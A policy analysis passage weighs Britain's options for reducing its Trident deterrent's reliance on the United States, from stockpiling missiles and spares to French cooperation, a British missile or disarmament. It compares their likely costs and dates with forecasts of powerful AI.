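If all of its roughly 46 missiles were in Scotland when American support stopped, Britain could fill two submarines for about five years instead of two and a half. More spare parts might matter even more, because the equipment aboard the submarines would probably fail before the missiles did.

The missiles would still age at Coulport, where nobody can overhaul them, and some warhead parts would decay in storage. The United States no longer builds the missiles, so Britain could not add many to its total and would mostly be moving missiles it already owns across the Atlantic.

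No government has published a cost for this, but it should be small compared with the £47 billion that the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Investment Plan* (2026) allots to submarines over four years. The United States would have to release the missiles and sell the parts, but Britain has a good claim to both under the 1963 treaty. Britain could also present the request as a precaution against the supply shortages that worry the US Navy.

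### Servicing the missiles in Britain

The Liberal Democrats' *Britain's nuclear deterrent depends on Trump. It's time to change that* proposes a two-step plan. Britain would first learn to maintain its existing missiles at home, then have British replacements ready when the Trident II D5 wears out, which the party expects in 2042. The first step has a precedent, since Britain used to service its Polaris missiles at Coulport.

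A British plant would end the trips to Kings Bay, but it would still need American rocket motors, guidance parts and technical documents. If Washington stopped supplying them, the plant would have to rely on whatever spares Britain had saved. Britain would therefore need American help to build the plant, and a large reserve of parts to make it useful in a dispute with the United States.

A former official told The Economist that a British equivalent of Kings Bay would be "extraordinarily expensive". Ministers expected to save £700 million by using the American facility. That is well over £2 billion at today's prices, and it probably understates what a British facility would cost now, because Britain has since lost the workforce as well as the plant.

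The Liberal Democrats call this a short-term measure, which looks optimistic. The 2026 investment plan still lists completing Mensa, the long-delayed warhead assembly plant, as future work. Like Mensa, a missile plant would handle large quantities of explosive material under strict safety rules. If the plant took ten to fifteen years, it would open between 2037 and 2042, in time to overhaul each of today's missiles about once before they retired. It could then service the next American version, but Britain would still be buying American missiles.

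The plan's nuclear chapter pays for submarines, warheads, docks, reactor fuel and training. It contains nothing about overhauling missiles in Britain.

### A second weapon, carried by aircraft

Britain has had no nuclear weapon outside its submarines since 1998. In *The UK’s return to ‘the sub-strategic nuclear game’* (2026), a paper for the think tank Policy Exchange, Professor Wyn Bowen of King's College London argues that Britain should acquire one under its own control. He wants a smaller weapon, separate from Trident, so that Britain can answer a limited Russian nuclear strike and be a more convincing second centre of decision in NATO.

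Other supporters want much the same weapon for different reasons. The Council on Geostrategy's *Rebuilding the ladder* says Britain is missing a rung on the ladder of escalation between conventional war and an all-out nuclear attack. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Under my parapluie* (2026) calls the idea of a ladder absurd, but still recommends that Britain restore an air-launched weapon in the long term. It favours a single warning shot, as in French doctrine. A Trident submarine can already fire one missile with one small warhead, but the launch could reveal the position of the only boat on patrol.

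A nuclear force of aircraft and cruise missiles would give Britain something to fall back on if the Trident II D5 developed a fault or the United States refused to service it. But aircraft at known bases are easier to destroy than a hidden submarine, and cruise missiles have a shorter range than ballistic missiles and are easier to shoot down. The 2013 review concluded that a force of this kind might deter a major nuclear power only if Britain acted with its nuclear allies, so it would be a poor replacement for Trident if Britain had to act alone.

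The warhead would take longest. According to the review, British industry could probably build a stealthy cruise missile by 2035, but its warhead would take 24 years, against 17 for a new Trident warhead. The Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) is organised around Trident and would have to maintain the Trident warheads at the same time. It would also have to develop most of the non-nuclear parts without American help. It could not simply reuse an existing warhead, because Trident warheads are too big for a cruise missile and would undergo very different stresses in flight, as The Economist explains.

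The review expected the weapon in 2040, 24 years after an assumed start in 2016. Britain did not start, so a programme of the same length beginning in 2027 would end in 2051. A rushed programme might have taken 19 years, which would now mean 2046, but the first warheads would probably have needed modifying within a decade. The review put the cost of the warhead alone at £8 billion to £10 billion in 2012 prices, or very roughly £12 billion to £15 billion today. It also added the cost of two submarines to every alternative, to fill the gap until 2040. That cost no longer applies because Britain is building four Dreadnoughts anyway, but the air-launched weapon would now add to the nuclear budget.

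The choice of aircraft also affects how dependent Britain would remain. The review's fast-jet option used the F-35, which relies on American software and parts. The European-built Typhoon would avoid most of that dependence, but the government plans to keep it only into the 2040s, so a weapon that arrived in 2051 would have to be carried by the Typhoon's successor.

Britain has tried to reduce its dependence before. Between 1976 and 1994 it secretly sought an air-launched nuclear missile with either American or French help, according to The Spectator Australia. In 1990 France offered to share a warhead design that fitted one of its own missiles. Britain declined, but called the offer "one we might revert to later". A similar offer today might save several years.

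The government has rejected a second British system. The Commons Defence Committee had not seen enough evidence to recommend one, but it asked ministers to explain in detail why they had ruled it out. Allison reports that they answered that submarines remain "the most effective and proportionate means" because of their survivability, assurance and operational independence. This is a reasonable answer about how to deter Russia with a limited budget, but it does not address what happens if American supplies stop.

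### American bombs on British aircraft

Instead, the government decided in 2025 to buy F-35A fighters and join NATO's nuclear mission, in which allied aircraft can carry American B61-12 bombs. The investment plan includes twelve of the fighters, according to the UK Defence Journal.

Bowen sees merit in the purchase because it lets Britain carry more of NATO's nuclear burden. But the bombs stay in American custody until Washington authorises their release, so a British prime minister could refuse to let a British pilot take off but could not order a nuclear strike with these aircraft alone. The arrangement resembles the dual-key Thor missiles of the late 1950s much more than Trident. Britain would also rely on the United States for the bombs and for the aircraft's software and parts.

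ECFR's *From reliance to dependence* argues that investing in the ability to drop American bombs "defies logic", and that Britain should strengthen its force with France instead. Buying that ability does not make Trident more dependent on the United States, but it does mean that Washington has a real veto over Britain's only new nuclear role.

### What France could provide

In the Northwood Declaration, signed in July 2025, Britain and France said that their nuclear forces "are independent, but can be coordinated", and that any extreme threat to Europe would prompt a response by both countries (CSIS, *Northwood Declaration*). They deliberately left the nature of that response ambiguous, according to OSW (2025), a Polish research centre. According to Fayet, they also set up a joint steering group but gave no further guidance on how to cooperate.

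The Northwood Declaration may make Russia less sure that it could deal with Britain and France one at a time, but it does not give Britain missiles, spare parts or overhaul facilities. The two countries considered building a missile together in the late 1980s, and their interest in nuclear cooperation has risen and fallen with their confidence in the United States, according to IISS's *The Northwood Declaration* (2025).

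Buying French missiles would reduce the dependence much more. Chatham House thinks this could be quicker than developing a British missile, if the French ones could work in British submarines. On published figures, France's M51 would not fit, because it is about 2.3 metres across and the Dreadnoughts' launch tubes are about 2.2. The Trident II D5 is about 2.1. France would have to make a narrower missile, or Britain would have to rebuild the submarines' missile compartments.

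Britain would also need a warhead to fit the new missile. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids France to give Britain complete nuclear weapons, but does not forbid cooperation on missiles. If AWE needed the 17 years given in the review for a new ballistic missile warhead, work started in 2027 would finish in 2044, at an unknown price.

Washington might still have a say, because the 1963 treaty restricts foreign access to American missile equipment and AWE's knowledge includes American secrets that Britain may not pass on freely. John Walker, a former British arms control official, told The Economist that it is sometimes hard to "disentangle" American information from British.

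Britain would also exchange one supplier for another. In March 2026 Emmanuel Macron offered to extend French nuclear protection to interested European allies, but kept the weapons under exclusive French control. France is closer to Britain than the United States is and shares more of its exposure to Russia, which makes it a better partner in some crises. But British missiles would then depend on French elections, and the president elected in 2027 may see Britain very differently from Macron.

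### German money

In August 2026 the Telegraph reported that German officials were considering a contribution to Britain's nuclear programme. Berlin preferred working with the existing British and French forces to building its own, according to the UK Defence Journal's *Germany reportedly considers helping fund UK nukes*. Two days later the German government denied that it was in talks about financing Trident.

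RUSI's *British–German Nuclear Cooperation*, by Darya Dolzikova and Sidharth Kaushal, advises against direct German funding. They worry that a country paying a meaningful share would expect Britain to consult it about the force, though they do not think Germany would gain a veto over a launch. They also worry that future German governments or parliaments could withdraw the money. With German funding, the force's upkeep would depend on a second foreign government. Dolzikova and Kaushal would prefer Germany to share the burden in other ways and to coordinate its conventional forces with the British deterrent.

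Money would help most with developing a British missile, which is the option Britain can least afford. Money could pay for a factory, but it would not quickly produce engineers who have built a submarine-launched missile.

### A British ballistic missile

Ed Davey argued for a British missile in an exchange with Keir Starmer on 18 March 2026. Starmer objected that Davey could not explain what his plan would cost or how it would work, according to Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026). Davey asked whether Starmer really thought Britain could not do what the French can.

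Starmer was right about the cost, which the Liberal Democrats put only at "billions over the next two decades". But he gave no figure either, and nobody can judge the American option fairly without one. Davey's comparison with France is weaker than it sounds, because France has built submarine missiles continuously since the 1960s, while Britain cancelled its own large ballistic missile, Blue Streak, in 1960.

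Dominic Cummings, formerly Boris Johnson's chief adviser, claims that reproducing all the American infrastructure would cost more than £100 billion. He seems to mean much more than the missile, and The Economist gives no breakdown. Spread over twenty years, £100 billion would be £5 billion a year, about 7% of the £74 billion defence budget planned for 2027–28. Britain could pay that if it wanted the missile badly enough, but it would have to give up a lot of other things.

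Past programmes give a rough idea of how long a British missile would take. The US Navy began work on Polaris in 1956 and sent it to sea in 1960, but it had enormous resources and a tolerance for risk that no British ministry now has. France took about ten years to develop the M51, and its industry was already experienced. Britain would first have to build plants for very large solid-fuel motors and arrange somewhere to test the missile, so fifteen to twenty years seems realistic, which would mean 2042 to 2047. The Liberal Democrats' date is possible, but it leaves no room for the delays that British nuclear projects usually have.

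An all-British missile would end the reliance on Kings Bay and on American fire-control software. Britain would not need American consent as long as it did not copy protected technology. It would still need American parts for its warheads unless it replaced those too. Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control specialist, believes that only the United States makes some of the ultralight material that carries radiation between the two stages of a thermonuclear weapon. A missile that could carry Astraea would also need a British aeroshell in place of the American one.

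The investment plan promises that work to define what should follow the Dreadnoughts will start before the next election. This is the best opportunity in official plans for a British missile, but the present missiles will need replacing about twenty years before the Dreadnoughts, which should serve into the 2060s. A government that decided on the submarines and missiles separately could easily buy American missiles again in the 2040s because nothing else was ready.

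### The risk of starting to leave

If Britain decided to leave Trident, the United States could respond by ending its support before Britain had a substitute. Congress might reasonably ask why the Navy should give scarce rocket motors to a departing customer. If support ended three years into a fifteen-year replacement programme and the existing force lasted another five years, Britain would have no reliable deterrent for seven years.

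The 2013 review recognised part of this problem. It said that American help with parts for a different warhead would depend on whether Washington was willing to provide it while also supporting the current warhead. The review's cheaper alternatives to Trident therefore assumed American help.

It is still possible for leaving to be the safer choice. Suppose Washington has a 1% chance of cutting Britain off in any year. Over forty years, the chance that it does so at least once is 33%. If starting a British programme doubled the yearly risk but ended the dependence after fifteen years, the total risk would fall to 26%. If the programme took twenty-five years, the risk would rise to 40%, and Britain would have been safer staying where it was. (These numbers are invented, and they treat a cut-off as equally bad whenever it comes.)

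Nobody knows whether the yearly risk would double. The Trump administration wants Europeans to pay for more of their own defence, so it might welcome a British missile or at least not care. American officials secretly helped France with its missiles in the 1970s, after France had built a force of its own. But no country has ever left an arrangement like Britain's.

Britain could reduce the risk by taking the steps in the right order. Bringing missiles and spares home first would let it keep Trident running for longer after a cut-off, and would not look like leaving the arrangement. Work on the long-range conventional missiles that Britain is developing with Germany could train some of the engineers needed to build a nuclear one. Announcing a British replacement for the Trident II D5 before taking either step would be the most dangerous way to begin.

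### Comparing the clocks

Only the air-launched weapon has an official timescale. The other dates below are rough estimates that assume a start in 2027, and all of them could slip.

| Option | What it removes | What it leaves | Public cost | Possible date | American consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More missiles and spares in Britain | The risk of losing missiles held in Georgia | Ageing missiles that Britain cannot overhaul | None published | 2028–30 | Yes |
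| Servicing in Britain | Trips to Kings Bay | American parts and documents | None published; probably several billion pounds | 2037–42 | Yes |
| British air-launched weapon | Reliance on a single missile type | Trident's existing dependence | £12–15 billion for the warhead alone, updated from 2013 | 2046–51 | Perhaps, for warhead parts |
| French missile | The American missile | Dependence on France | None published | About 2044 | Perhaps, for shared secrets |
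| British ballistic missile | The American missile and its servicing | American warhead parts, unless Britain replaces them too | Over £100 billion for all the infrastructure, as claimed by Cummings | 2042–47 | No, for an all-British design |

Published forecasts of very powerful AI cover an even wider range. At the early end is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, although several of them thought a later date more likely. *AI 2027* imagined AI taking over most AI research during 2027 and becoming far more capable than people by the end of that year. At the late end is a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in late 2023. The combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 50% date had moved thirteen years earlier since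 a similar survey in 2022, which suggests the estimate was not very stable. AI has advanced a great deal since both forecasts.

If the early forecasts are roughly right, Britain has time only to bring home missiles and buy spares. If very powerful AI arrives around 2040, a British servicing plant might be open by then. The survey's middle date would leave time for a French or British missile, but only if work started almost at once and went well.

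Britain might have several more years after such AI arrived, because the United States would still have to build the hardware that could make its advantage decisive. A British missile would be most useful if the American lead became large but never complete.

The government's investment plan gives £100 million over four years to an AI programme called Project FRONTIER and related work, partly for "preparedness for Transformational AI". Janes reports that the nuclear programme will get £63.3 billion over the same period. The plan's chapter on the nuclear programme does not mention AI.

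### Whether AI could speed up the work

The same AI might help Britain build a substitute faster. Much of warhead design is computer modelling, and missile engineers spend years on simulation, software and finding faults. AI could speed up a lot of this work and help make up for Britain's shortage of specialists.

The physical work would be harder to shorten. Because Britain cannot test a nuclear weapon, AWE relies on hydrodynamic trials of mock-ups, which the 2013 review expected to set the pace for the first decade or so. A long series of safety and performance tests would come next, followed by manufacture. If nine of the 24 years were design and calculation, and AI made that part ten times faster, the programme would still take about 16 years.

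Better models could also reduce the number of trials, and robots might eventually build factories faster than people do. An official would still have to decide that an untested warhead was safe to put in a submarine with more than a hundred people aboard, and might trust an AI's calculations less than slower experiments.

The 24-year estimate was probably too cautious for an emergency. The Economist reports that critics contested it, and thinks a crash programme could be quicker, though the lack of nuclear testing would slow it down. With good AI, a government in such an emergency might produce a cruise missile warhead in perhaps twelve to fifteen years. That would be much faster, but the present force could probably keep up continuous patrols for only two to five years.

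Britain would also need AI that it was free to use. American companies train their public models to refuse to help with nuclear weapons, and a special version would need approval from the US government, whose support Britain would be trying to do without. Running a British or open-weight model on AWE's own computers would avoid this, so buying those computers now might shorten the programme more than starting it a year earlier.

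### Spending the money on something else

Many people think that Britain should not pay for any of the more ambitious options. One group would put conventional forces first. Desmaele and Cooper (2026) question the belief that Europe needs more ways to use nuclear weapons in a limited war, and look to conventional forces instead. The Adam Smith Institute summarises a common version of this view, which is that the deterrent is adequate but Britain could not sustain a full-scale conventional war against Russia. (Its own essay disagrees, and asks for another submarine and a tactical nuclear weapon. The submarine would make the force harder to destroy, but it would carry more American missiles.)

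Britain has stronger reasons to spend on conventional forces than on a new nuclear missile. Nuclear work already takes about a fifth of the defence budget and could reach a quarter. Russia is more likely to cut an undersea cable or attack a small NATO country than to launch nuclear missiles at London, and Britain needs ships, aircraft and ammunition to respond to those more likely threats. New conventional weapons could also be ready years before a nuclear missile.

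However, they would not replace Trident, because a larger army could not deter a nuclear attack on Britain if the United States had withdrawn its protection. Britain would also still depend on the United States in other ways. ECFR's *Escaping the special relationship* points out that Americans hold all the top NATO jobs, and that the alliance's communications and intelligence systems rely largely on American technology companies. Nick Witney had argued in February for reducing the dependence. In July, his *Behind the curve* (2026) criticised the investment plan as weighed down by the habits of the defence establishment, while the public seemed readier for change.

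Peace campaigners want Britain to give up nuclear weapons altogether. The Morning Star's *Anti-war campaigners slam Lib Dem leader's calls for Britain to build its* (2026) reports that they warned Davey's plan would cost hundreds of billions of pounds, force deep cuts to public services and provoke more wars. Their cost figure is no better supported than Davey's.

Disarmament would end the dependence faster than any other option, and Britain would not need American permission. It would also free most of the money now spent on warheads and missile submarines, though Britain would still have to pay to dismantle them safely. But Britain would lose its protection against nuclear threats from Russia and would probably rely more on American or French promises. It could not easily reverse the decision, because the skilled workers at Aldermaston and Barrow would disperse within a few years.

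The case for disarmament is stronger for someone who expects a complete American advantage within twenty years, because a new missile might be obsolete soon after it arrived. Someone who expects a smaller lead, or none, has more reason to pay for the missile. A stock of spares and missiles in Scotland would be useful in either case until the force retired, and Britain could ask for it while relations are still good enough for Washington to agree.
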